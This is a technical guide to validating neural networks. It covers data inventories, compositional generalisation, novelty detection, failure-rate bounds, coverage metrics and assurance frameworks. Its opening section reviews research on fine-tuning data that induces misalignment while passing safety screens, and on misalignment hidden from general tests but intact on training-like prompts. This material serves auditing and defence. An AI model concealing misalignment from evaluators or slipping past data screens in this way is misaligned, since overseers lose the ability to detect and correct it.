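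Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict a model's preferences without choosing a direction for each trait. They averaged the untrained model's activations over the training data, added a multiple of this average to its activations on test questions, and recorded the answers. The training data appeared unrelated to the preferences they induced, and neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o found anything in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite:

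| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close, the third is far too low and the last is in the wrong direction. The researchers also tried several multiples and reported the best result. An auditor who doesn't yet know the answer couldn't tell which result was best.

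Reading the data can still help if the reader looks for broad patterns. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a language model searches a data set and rates how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how common each failure is and how often the model being fine-tuned already shows it. On new models and data sets, this method predicted which failures would increase with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for leading language models that made the forecast directly. Removing the suspicious examples usually reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear.

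No screen of this kind can prove that a data set is safe. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still produce a misaligned model.

### What to check, and when

Before training, a validator can add the source, format and framing of the examples to the inventory, then calculate projection differences for the traits that would matter most. If the data pair a preferred answer with a rejected one, the validator can also search for unwanted lessons without listing them beforehand. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) does this by testing which sparse-autoencoder features differ between the preferred and rejected answers. In Dolci, a widely used public data set, the test pointed to unwanted lessons such as flattery and weaker safeguards.

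The validator can compare the model with earlier versions during and after training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does this by projecting every checkpoint onto a set of trait directions. Comparison with a second model, fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind and format, shows how much of any shift comes from fine-tuning in general. Wang and colleagues also ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without their misalignment prompts, and the toxic feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A validator who doesn't know which failure to expect could start with such a list.

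Only behavioural tests can establish how often the model misbehaves, in what way and under which prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways, so the results need breaking down by type. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer a way to estimate the rate in one subject from the rate in another:

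Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For example, if α were −0.5 and β were 0.8, a rate of 84% on medical questions would predict 62% on home repairs. The researchers fitted α and β on other models and predicted the rates for a model they had left out. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, so the formula can help testers decide where to test first, but they still need to run the tests.

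Some test prompts should closely resemble the training data, with the same format and system prompt. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite work in which later training on harmless data hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts like those in the original training. The same may be true of a remedy from Wang and colleagues, who reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% with 35 training steps on secure code.

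The number of answers also limits what a clean result can show. Vetter and colleagues collected 240 answers from each model, 30 for each of eight questions. If none of 240 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate on those questions could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that answers a million such questions a day would give 12,000 misaligned answers a day.

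## Test whether the network can handle the gaps in the data

The inventory's grid of combinations shows where the training data have few or no examples. Some of these cases will come up when the network is in use, and its accuracy on familiar inputs is weak evidence of how it will handle them.

A gap can be an unseen combination of familiar values, such as a red square cap when the network has trained only on red round caps and blue square ones. The network then only has to combine values it has already trained on. A gap can also be a value outside the familiar range, such as a 95-year-old patient when the oldest in the data was 80. The network then has to extend a pattern past age 80, and the data don't show how it continues.

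### Predict where an unseen combination will land

Suppose the factory adds blue round caps to the training set, so that only red square caps are missing. A layer with two activations puts red round caps at (3, 1), blue round caps at (1, 1) and blue square caps at (1, 3). Among round caps, changing blue to red adds (2, 0). If the change has the same effect on square caps, red square caps should be at (1, 3) + (2, 0) = (3, 3).

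A layer that works this way has *linear factorisation*, which means that its representation of a combination is the sum of one vector for each part:

h(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape)

In the example, u is (3, 0) for red and (1, 0) for blue, and v is (0, 1) for round and (0, 3) for square.

Training tends to put the boundary between red and blue midway between the closest examples, which here is where the first activation equals 2. Red squares at (3, 3) would be well on the red side. But if photographs of some red squares landed at (1.2, 2.9), the network would still classify their shape correctly but classify their colour as blue.

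A probe trained on all four kinds of cap could put its boundary at 1.1 and get every colour right. An auditor who saw only that probe's score would correctly conclude that the layer encodes colour, but could miss that the network gets the colour of red squares wrong.

The usual score for linear factorisation is

R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h is an actual representation, ĥ is the closest approximation by a sum of one vector per value, and h̄ is the average of all the representations. As before, 1 is a perfect fit. With red squares at (1.2, 2.9), the score for the four kinds of cap is 0.88, which looks good even though the network misreads every red square. It is therefore worth measuring how far each unseen combination lies from its predicted position as well. For the red squares this distance is 1.8, almost as large as the distance of 2 between red and blue round caps.

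### Which combinations the data must contain

The prediction for red square caps depends on the blue round caps. Without the blue round caps, leaving only red round and blue square ones, the difference between (3, 1) and (1, 3) could come from colour, shape or both, so the red square caps could be at any position.

Even two combinations for every value may not be enough:

| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
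|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | seen | seen | – | – |
| Square | seen | seen | – | – |
| Triangle | – | – | seen | seen |
| Star | – | – | seen | seen |

Adding any vector to "triangle" and "star" and subtracting it from "green" and "yellow" leaves all eight seen positions unchanged but moves the red triangle, so the data can't determine where the red triangle should be. To determine the positions of unseen combinations, the seen cells have to link all the values. They do in the inventory's example grid, where round and square both appear in blue, square and triangle both appear in green, and so on back to round.

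Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that classifies all the unseen combinations correctly, when the seen cells form such a cycle. They assume that the network already factorises both variables, that the vectors for the *n* values of each variable together span 2n − 1 dimensions, and that every seen combination has the same number of images.

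The proof treats the 2n seen combinations as 2n independent equations, but one of them is redundant. Their follow-up paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), shows that this does no harm, because the remaining freedom only shifts a constant from one variable's vectors to another's, which leaves every sum the same. For *m* variables with n values each, 1 + m(n − 1) well-chosen combinations are enough. That is 7 of the 16 combinations in the four-by-four grid, and 21 of the more than one million combinations of twenty yes/no variables.

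When variables interact, the data must cover more combinations. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that if two models' features match on the observed combinations, they also match on any combination that is a weighted sum of those, provided the weights add up to 1. For example, red square equals red round plus blue square minus blue round. The theorem also allows for interactions, such as a paint that looks different on square caps. If the twenty variables interact only in pairs, the theorem requires 211 combinations: one starting point, 20 single changes and 190 double changes.

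These results show what is possible if the representations have the right form, but they don't show that training produces it.

### How coverage affects learning

Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on images in which they controlled two variables, such as digit and colour. When each variable had three values and the training data included two combinations for each value, accuracy was near 100% on seen combinations but fell sharply on unseen ones, by around 78% for recognising digits. In every data set, though, accuracy on at least one variable fell by only 3% to 17%. This could happen if the network relied mainly on the easier variable when predicting both.

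They then increased the share of combinations in the training data, using the largest number of values each data set allowed. They also trained probes on all the combinations to find out what the networks encoded.

| Share of combinations seen | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Poor |
| 25% to 75% | Reaches 100% | 60% to 80% | Starts to appear |
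| Above 75% | Stays high | Above 90% on most data sets | R² above 0.8 |

In the middle row, a probe can read each variable perfectly, but the network still gets many unseen combinations wrong. With 60,000 training images of coloured digits in both cases, accuracy on unseen combinations was 66% when the images covered 40% of the combinations and 95% when they covered 80%.

The 75% figure isn't a general safety threshold. On a data set of irregular shapes, accuracy on unseen combinations was only 80% even with 92% coverage. In the experiment with three values per variable, the networks had seen two thirds of the combinations and still did badly, so the number of values per variable matters as well as the share of combinations covered. The researchers also picked the best version of each network by its score on the unseen combinations. A developer can't do that for a real gap, so accuracy in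 practice may be lower.

Collecting more images of the same combinations helped little. With four times as much data, the drops on unseen combinations were still 60% to 80%. But each value occurred in only one combination in that test, so the two variables were as inseparable as in the original caps. More images also didn't help in a further experiment with photographs of real objects, which is better evidence because each value occurred in two combinations.

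*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) shows that increasing data and model size does lead networks to handle new combinations, as long as the training data sufficiently cover the space of tasks. This is compatible with the less optimistic result from Uselis and colleagues, because they added data without improving coverage.

### Why reliable generalisation requires factorisation

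In these experiments, coverage raised both R² and accuracy on unseen combinations, so they don't show that the network needs factorisation to succeed. The 2026 paper by Uselis and colleagues proves that it does under the following conditions:

- Every variable has two values.
- The layers that produce the representation stay fixed, and gradient descent trains only a linear classifier for each variable, using the standard cross-entropy loss.
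- The classifiers are right on every combination, whichever of the permitted training sets they learn from.
- They also give each input the same probabilities, whichever of those sets they learn from.

The permitted training sets can be all those that contain one more than half of the combinations, or all those that consist of one combination plus every other that differs from it in a single variable. In either case, the proof shows that the representations must factorise and that the directions for different variables must be orthogonal (at right angles).

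One permitted set of caps contains blue round, red round and blue square. Gradient descent eventually approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, so the red round cap, as the only red one, must lie on the edge of that margin. In another permitted set, a different cap is the only one of its colour, so it must lie on the edge too. Since the probabilities must be the same for every set, the boundary can't move. Every kind of cap therefore lies on the edge of the same margin, and its colour score doesn't depend on its shape.

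The widest-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the classes. By comparing neighbouring training sets, the researchers prove that this line can join two caps that differ only in colour. Changing the colour from blue to red therefore always adds the same vector, 2w/‖w‖², where w contains the colour classifier's weights. When w = (1, 0), this vector is the (2, 0) from the example. Changing the shape doesn't affect the colour score, so its vector must be orthogonal to w.

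Red squares at (1.2, 2.9) break these conditions in two ways. A colour classifier trained on the other three kinds of cap misclassifies red squares. A classifier trained on every kind except blue rounds puts its boundary so close to the blue squares that it classifies blue rounds as red.

Real training rarely meets these conditions. Developers train the whole network, usually once, on one data set, and small differences in probability between training sets may not matter. The paper also includes examples in which linear classifiers get every combination right although R² is as low as 0.32. A low R² is therefore a reason to test unseen combinations more thoroughly, but it does not prove that the network will fail on them.

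### How current vision models score

Uselis and colleagues also measured factorisation in widely used vision models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, on three data sets with four to seven variables each. They first whitened the representations, rescaling them so that every direction had the same variance. Without whitening, a variable with a large effect on the representation can hide a poor result for another. In one constructed case, the representation contained no information about the second variable, yet R² was 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after.

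The models' whitened scores were between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. These scores aren't comparable with the threshold of 0.8 for the networks trained from scratch, because those networks had only two variables and their scores were not whitened. Directions for different variables were nearly orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model.

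The researchers then trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Models with higher R² scores were more accurate on the unseen combinations in all three data sets. This makes R² a useful way to compare models, but a model that is better overall could score higher on both measures without one causing the other.

Results can also depend on the kind of image. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Support×Operation Factorization*, edited three regions of each image in three ways, such as changing the hue of a floor or adding stripes to a wall. They trained a readout on frozen DINOv3 activations to identify what had changed and where, using eight of the nine combinations, and tested it on the ninth. Accuracy was about 77% on simple rendered scenes and 76% on photographs, but only 57% on scenes from a different rendering program. The ninth combination was held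 out only from the readout's training, and DINOv3 may have been trained on similar images.

How much of a combination is new also matters. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models on six data sets to study this. Suppose caps also vary in size, and the training data include no small red square caps. In an easy version of the test, the data still include small red caps, small square caps and red square caps. In a hard version, all three of those pairs are missing. On two of the data sets, most models were almost perfect when they had seen every pair of values, but struggled when pairs were missing. An auditor should therefore usually prioritize a missing pair in the inventory over a missing triple.

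In these tests, pretrained models that were trained further generally did worse than models trained from scratch. Uselis and colleagues found the opposite with frozen pretrained models. Further training may damage useful structure in a pretrained model, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure, including how they score answers. Camposampiero and colleagues count an image as correct only if the model gets every variable right, so a model that reads each of five variables correctly 90% of the time would score 59% if its errors were independent.

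Changing the architecture helped more than choosing a different standard network. On a data set of abstract figures, a ResNet-18 scored 11%, while a version with a separate network for each variable scored 76%. Separating only the first layer gave 66% and increased the number of weights by at most 16%.

### Values outside the familiar range

None of the models that Camposampiero and colleagues trained could properly handle values that were entirely missing from the training data. This is partly a consequence of the test's design, because a classifier never learns to answer "huge" if no huge caps occur in training. Varying something the network doesn't have to name, such as the brightness of the lamp, would be more informative.

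Networks also have a more general problem with values outside the training range. Each ReLU unit computes a straight line with one bend, so beyond the last bend the network continues in a straight line. Suppose a network learns y = x² by joining the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) with straight lines. Beyond x = 3 it continues with the last slope, 5, so at x = 6 it predicts 24 instead of 36.

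Changing the form of the input can help a network extrapolate. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) describes networks that predict how objects move under gravity and do badly with unfamiliar masses or distances. They extrapolated better when the researchers added an input, the mass times the displacement between two objects, divided by the cube of their distance. This input contained no new information, but it left the network only a linear function to learn. The form of the input also mattered in the orbit experiments, but changing it in this way requires someone to know the right formula.

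### Measure how far an input is from the training data

If a network can't handle an unfamiliar input, a detector could at least pass it to a person. One common approach is to compare its representation h with those of the training examples. The nearest-neighbour distance is

d(h) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

where h₍ₖ₎ is the *k*th closest training representation. Setting *k* to 10, for example, prevents a single odd training example from making a novel input look familiar.

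The Mahalanobis distance instead compares h with the average training representation μ:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. If two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a point 10 units from the average along the first has a Mahalanobis distance of 1. A point 5 units away along the second has a distance of 5, so it is more unusual even though it is closer. When the classes form separate groups, it makes sense to calculate the distance to each class average and use the smallest. For a layer with 1,000 activations, the auditor needs more than 1,000 examples to estimate Σ well enough to invert it, unless they simplify the matrix.

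Either distance needs a threshold. *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data* (2020) uses the 95th or 99th percentile of the Mahalanobis distance in the training data, measured between inputs rather than activations. For inputs beyond the threshold, it replaces the nonlinear model's prediction with a linear model's, which often avoids very bad results. For activations, an auditor should set the threshold with familiar examples held out of training, because the activations of training examples may be unusually close together. A 99th-percentile threshold will flag about 10,000 of every million familiar inputs.

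Distance does not measure whether the network's answer is right. Suppose the training caps of each kind lie within 0.3 of their average position, and the detector flags any cap more than 0.5 from every average.

| Position of red squares | Distance to nearest average | Detector | Colour reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 2.0 | Novel | Red (correct) |
| (1.2, 2.9) | 0.2 | Familiar | Blue (wrong) |

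The detector flags the red squares the network can handle and misses the ones it can't. A detector based only on distance is therefore poorly suited to unseen combinations, because a factorised network should put them somewhere new.

### Feature collapse

The red squares in the second row are close to a case of *feature collapse*, in which the network represents a novel input much like familiar ones because it has discarded what made the input novel. If two inputs have exactly the same representation at a layer, no distance formula applied to that layer can distinguish them.

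As with neural collapse, nothing in training makes the network keep information that doesn't help it predict the labels. A network that sorts caps by colour can give a red triangle the same representation as a red round cap. This is harmless if the triangle belongs in the red bin. But a network that detects 14 conditions on X-rays might represent a scan showing a fifteenth condition much like a healthy scan, and the detector would not flag it as unusual.

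As with missing subclasses, an auditor can also measure distances in earlier layers or in embeddings from a separate model. But those layers or embeddings may have discarded the same detail, and the distances may be large for harmless novelties such as a new background. Liu and Chen's results are another reason for caution, because distance did not reveal the swaps that used their planted pathways.

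### Hold out some cells and test them

The most direct test is to create gaps where the data already contain the answers:

1. **Choose the cells.** Pick combinations that have plenty of examples and resemble the real gaps. If the real gap is a missing pair of values, remove every example of a similar pair. Keep enough other cells to link all the values.
2. **Train without them.** Train several networks from different random starting weights, and use only seen combinations to decide when to stop. If retraining the whole network costs too much, train only the last layers, but the result then applies only to those layers.
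3. **Measure factorisation.** Predict where each held-out combination should land, then record the distance to its actual position and the whitened R² for the grid. Compare both with an untrained network.
4. **Test accuracy.** Report accuracy for each variable in each held-out cell as well as the overall average, because one variable may fail while the others hold up.
5. **Repeat with a range.** Remove the oldest patients or the brightest photographs, and record both the network's errors and the detector's distances. The detector is useful only if it flags a large share of the errors.

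The deployed network will usually train on all the data, including the cells that the auditor held out. The test therefore measures how well this architecture and training method handle one kind of gap, and a real gap may be harder to handle than the ones tested. Some combinations are rare because they are physically unusual, and a rare disease may look different on a new scanner in a way that can't be predicted from any other cell.

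Even a few real examples from the gap are valuable. If the deployed network gets 10 independent red squares right, its error rate on red squares could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It would have to get 59 out of 59 right to bring that limit below 5%.

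## Decide what the findings let a validation case claim

A validation case is a written argument, with evidence, that a network will do its job under stated conditions. Findings about hidden layers rarely prove that it will. For example, you can know that a layer encodes shape without knowing how often the sorter puts a cap in the wrong bin. These findings are more useful for deciding which tests to run, which results to report separately and where to restrict the network's use.

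### Turn each finding into a requirement

| Finding | Action | What the case can then state |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses a shortcut | Collect data that break the correlation, retrain, and test cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer | The error rate on those cases |
| The task needs a variable that probes can't find | Test cases where the right answer depends on that variable | The error rate on those cases, or a limit on use |
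| A class contains an unlisted subclass | Label it in the test set | A separate error rate for the subclass |
| A combination of values has no examples | Collect some, or exclude the combination | An error rate, or a limit on use |
| The network encodes a sensitive variable but doesn't seem to use it | Compare error rates between groups at each new site | The error rate for each group |

Adding some counterexamples may not be enough to break a correlation. Suppose the factory adds 50 red square caps and 50 blue round ones to its 1,000 training images. Colour still gives the right answer for 1,000 of the 1,100 images, or 91%. Hermann and Lampinen's network favoured an easy variable that was right only 80% of the time, so the factory's network could still rely on colour. The factory should therefore repeat the test for colour after retraining. It should also repeat its other tests, because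 the old results describe the network before retraining.

An auditor who finds a subclass by studying the network's mistakes needs new examples to measure the network's error rate on that subclass. The auditor noticed the original examples because the network got many of them wrong, so their error rate is probably higher than that of the subclass as a whole.

A limit on use works only if someone can check whether a case falls within it before relying on the output. A hospital can exclude patients under 18 because it records their ages, but it can exclude "scans with an unusual texture" only if a person or a separate detector can recognise them. If nobody can enforce the limit, the team has to collect the missing examples or accept the risk openly.

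### Work out how many cases the claim needs

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With no failures in 300 cases, the bound is about 1%. If 30 of those cases belong to a subclass the auditor discovered, the bound for that subclass is about 10%.

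| Test result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 failures in 30 | 9.5% |
| 1 failure in 30 | 14.9% |
| 0 failures in 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 failure in 300 | 1.6% |
| 0 failures in 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 1% bound on the overall failure rate doesn't apply to the subclass alone. If the subclass makes up a tenth of all cases, the network could fail on 10% of it and never fail elsewhere, and the overall rate would still be 1%. If the subclass made up half the cases at a new site, the overall rate there would rise to 5%.

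To support a 1% bound on the subclass's failure rate, the team needs about 300 cases of it without a failure. Random sampling would take about 3,000 cases to find that many, but a team that finds the subclass early and can recognise it needs only another 270 cases of it.

Testing many subclasses weakens the claim about all of them together. Suppose a team tests ten subclasses with 30 cases each and finds no failures. Each 9.5% bound on the failure rate has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be about 40%. To be 95% confident in all ten at once, the team can replace 0.05 with 0.005 in the formula, which raises each bound to 16%.

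The cases also have to be independent, so 300 scans from 30 patients may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases. The bound applies only to the population the team sampled, so scans from one hospital can't give a bound for another, however many there are.

A claim for the cap sorter might therefore read:

*With 95% confidence, the sorter misplaces at most 1% of caps that arrive in the same mix as the 300 test caps. For ridged caps, the limit is 10%. Operators must remove triangular caps, which the team has not tested.*

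The team may have learned from the hidden layers that ridged caps need their own figure, but a good probe result alone isn't enough to lower that figure from 10%. The team would also need to know how often networks with similar results fail on such cases. That would take a collection of comparable networks with known failure rates, which few teams have.

### Measure a test set by the activations it produces

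Three hundred nearly identical photographs are a poor test, even if they satisfy the formula. Software testers check variety with *code coverage*, the share of a program's instructions that the tests run. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same instructions with different numbers.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. In every network tested, a small number of inputs reached 100% code coverage but less than 34% neuron coverage. Suppose a layer has four neurons and the threshold is 0.25. If one test produces activations of (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0) and another (0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5), neuron coverage is 75%, because only the second neuron never exceeds the threshold.

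Later versions record more detail. One divides each neuron's range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another checks for values outside the range seen in training.

*Surprise adequacy* measures how far a test input's activations lie from those of the training examples, much as a novelty detector does. *Surprise coverage* divides the range of distances into buckets and counts how many contain at least one test input. With ten equal buckets from 0 to 5, tests at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 1.7 and 4.1 fall into three buckets, for a score of 30%. A good score requires both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

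*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed a measure that also reflects how neurons vary together. For a layer with m neurons, its score is

(sum of the absolute values in the covariance matrix) / m²

The measure adds up these scores over all the layers, so it needs no threshold or buckets. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower the score, because it can lower the variance of a neuron's values. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

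The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, starting with 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. When the reviewers shuffled real test sets, the score varied by up to 10.42%. The last layer accounted for more than 89% of the total in every case, which makes a single score for the whole network misleading.

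### Does activation coverage track faults?

Coverage is useful for validation only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested this by correlating the coverage of many subsets of test data with the number of faults each subset revealed. The measures included neuron coverage, several refinements of it and two forms of surprise coverage. The paper concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached a similar conclusion about robustness.

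The evidence for the newer measure relies on *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny, deliberate changes that make a network give the wrong answer. The 2021 paper assumed that a set of these examples should have higher coverage than ordinary test images because it reveals more faults. Neuron coverage was often higher for the ordinary images, which the paper treated as a flaw in that measure.

Kim and colleagues rightly reject this assumption in their review. A test set of only rare, difficult cases can reveal many faults while leaving most normal behaviour untested, in which case its coverage should be low.

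They also tried artificial faults, using 101 *mutants*, which are networks with planted mistakes of the sort developers make. A test set "kills" a mutant if its results expose the mistake. The ordinary test set killed 44 mutants. A set of images with small adversarial changes that did not alter the original network's predictions killed 46, although the 2021 paper had assumed that such a set would be weaker. A difference of two mutants doesn't show that the altered images are better, but it casts doubt on the assumed ranking.

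The reviewers note that researchers still lack a comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks. They also cite work in which raising neuron coverage produced less natural inputs and sometimes reduced fault detection. *Input distribution coverage* is more promising, because the reviewers describe a strong correlation between it and fault detection. It uses a separate network to compress the inputs, then counts combinations of the resulting features. This method is closer to the pair and triple counts in the data inventory than to neuron coverage.

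Activation coverage is also circular in the same way as clustering a network's own activations. If the cap sorter has discarded information about shape, a test set can reach full coverage without containing both shapes. A validation case therefore shouldn't treat high coverage as evidence of a low failure rate, though low coverage can be a reason to look for missing kinds of test.

### What assurance frameworks require

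Assurance frameworks set out what evidence a developer should provide before people rely on a system. These four have different legal force:

| Framework | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Machine learning in autonomous systems | Voluntary guidance, February 2021 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Aviation | Guidance, March 2024; formal rules in preparation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published specification, December 2024 |
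| EU AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk AI systems in the EU | Law since August 2024, with later application dates |

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), sets out six stages for developers, from defining the safety requirements to deploying the model. Developers have to justify that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then verify the model on data that played no part in its development. An unlisted subclass may show that the data requirements left out a relevant difference between cases.

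The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data represent them. They also set numerical limits on how much worse the model may do on new data than on training data, and use a separate test set to check that the model stays within them. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates Issue 02 of the guidance to 6 March 2024 and lists an Issue 03 among the plans for 2024 to 2027.

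EASA is now turning the guidance into rules, with Issue 02 as the basis, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

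ISO/PAS 8800 extends existing safety standards for road vehicles to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the whole life of a data set, from requirements to maintenance, and calls for developers to build a safety argument that connects the data and tests to the risks on the road.

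Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must check the data for biases and gaps, and consider the place and setting in which people will use the system. A data inventory directly addresses these requirements. EASA wrote its proposal in response to the part of the Act that contains this article.

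The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A validation case should cite the dates in the version of the Act that applies when the team submits the case.

None of the four frameworks requires evidence from hidden layers in every case. AMLAS treats interpretability as a safety requirement only where it affects safety. EASA requires explanations suited to the people who need them but leaves the choice of method largely to the developer. A team can therefore submit probe results or clusters as supporting evidence, but this evidence doesn't replace the tests the frameworks require.

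Yang and colleagues noted in their 2024 X-ray study that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require clinical AI to be tested at other sites (external validation) and relied on the developer's own assessment.

### The case against judging a network by its outputs

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that how a network produces its answers can matter a great deal, even when the answers are right. They compared pairs of small networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the finished image shows the network's output for every position.

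One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent eventually produced an image of a skull. The researchers gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it in the usual way to copy the skull, and the two images looked the same.

The networks were very different internally. The bred network developed a symmetrical pattern in its early layers and reused it for both sides of the skull. The trained network built the sides separately, and its activations became symmetrical only at the output. Changing one weight in the bred network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the image in ways that had no clear meaning.

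Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it splits one idea into disconnected parts, and *entangled*, because unrelated parts interfere with one another. They suggest that fractures harm generalisation where data are sparse, because a rule learned in one context may not carry over to another. Fractures may also hinder further learning, because correcting one copy of a rule leaves the other copies unchanged.

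The researchers see signs of fracture in language models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese in all three. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 may have learned a single rule for addition, or may have seen enough examples to hide the fracture.

The skull experiment does not show that fractures harm generalisation. Both networks produce the same image, so there is no unseen part of it on which one succeeds and the other fails. Changing the weights is relevant to further training, but a deployed network with fixed weights doesn't change in this way. Picbreeder also differed from ordinary training in several ways, including its use of human choices and an architecture that grew over time, so the cause of the difference between the two networks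 is uncertain.

The GPT-3 example is better evidence of a failure to generalise, but the researchers found that failure by changing the question and checking the answer. Someone who believes that only external testing counts could accept the result and conclude that testers should vary the objects in arithmetic questions.

### Does a better representation help a network learn?

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested part of the argument by encouraging a network to form more regular representations. Two of the researchers had also worked on the skull paper. They added a second network, an autoencoder, which tries to compress and rebuild the first network's activations. The first network then minimises

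task error + λ × the autoencoder's reconstruction error

Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the extra term favours them. The autoencoder learns mainly from the activations it already reconstructs well, because it might otherwise adapt to the irregular ones and remove the pressure on the first network to change them.

They tried this on a small transformer that learned division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. Without the extra term, a typical run solved the training problems within 1,000 steps but stayed near 0% on held-out problems for tens of thousands more, solving them after about 79,000 steps. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*. With the extra term, the median network needed about a twelfth as many steps.

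This result supports the claim that regular representations can speed up learning. But both networks reached at least 99% accuracy on the held-out problems, so it doesn't show that one ended up more reliable than the other. The autoencoder adds computation to each step, and the extra term may help for reasons other than repairing fractures. Throughout the long delay, ordinary held-out tests also showed the failure to generalise, so detecting it didn't require looking inside the network.

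### Can hidden layers predict failures that held-out tests miss?

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Every training string either was properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or by just counting the two symbols. All the networks scored at least 99% on held-out strings of the same kind.

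The rules give different answers for strings such as )(, which has equal numbers of each symbol but in the wrong order. Some networks rejected these strings and others accepted them. A few one-layer networks classified them by the first symbol alone, although they didn't use that rule for familiar strings.

The researchers then examined attention only on familiar strings. In some networks, an attention head (one of several attention operations in a layer) distinguished the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. Attention patterns also helped predict which rule was used by networks left out of the analysis, beyond what could be predicted from their size and training settings.

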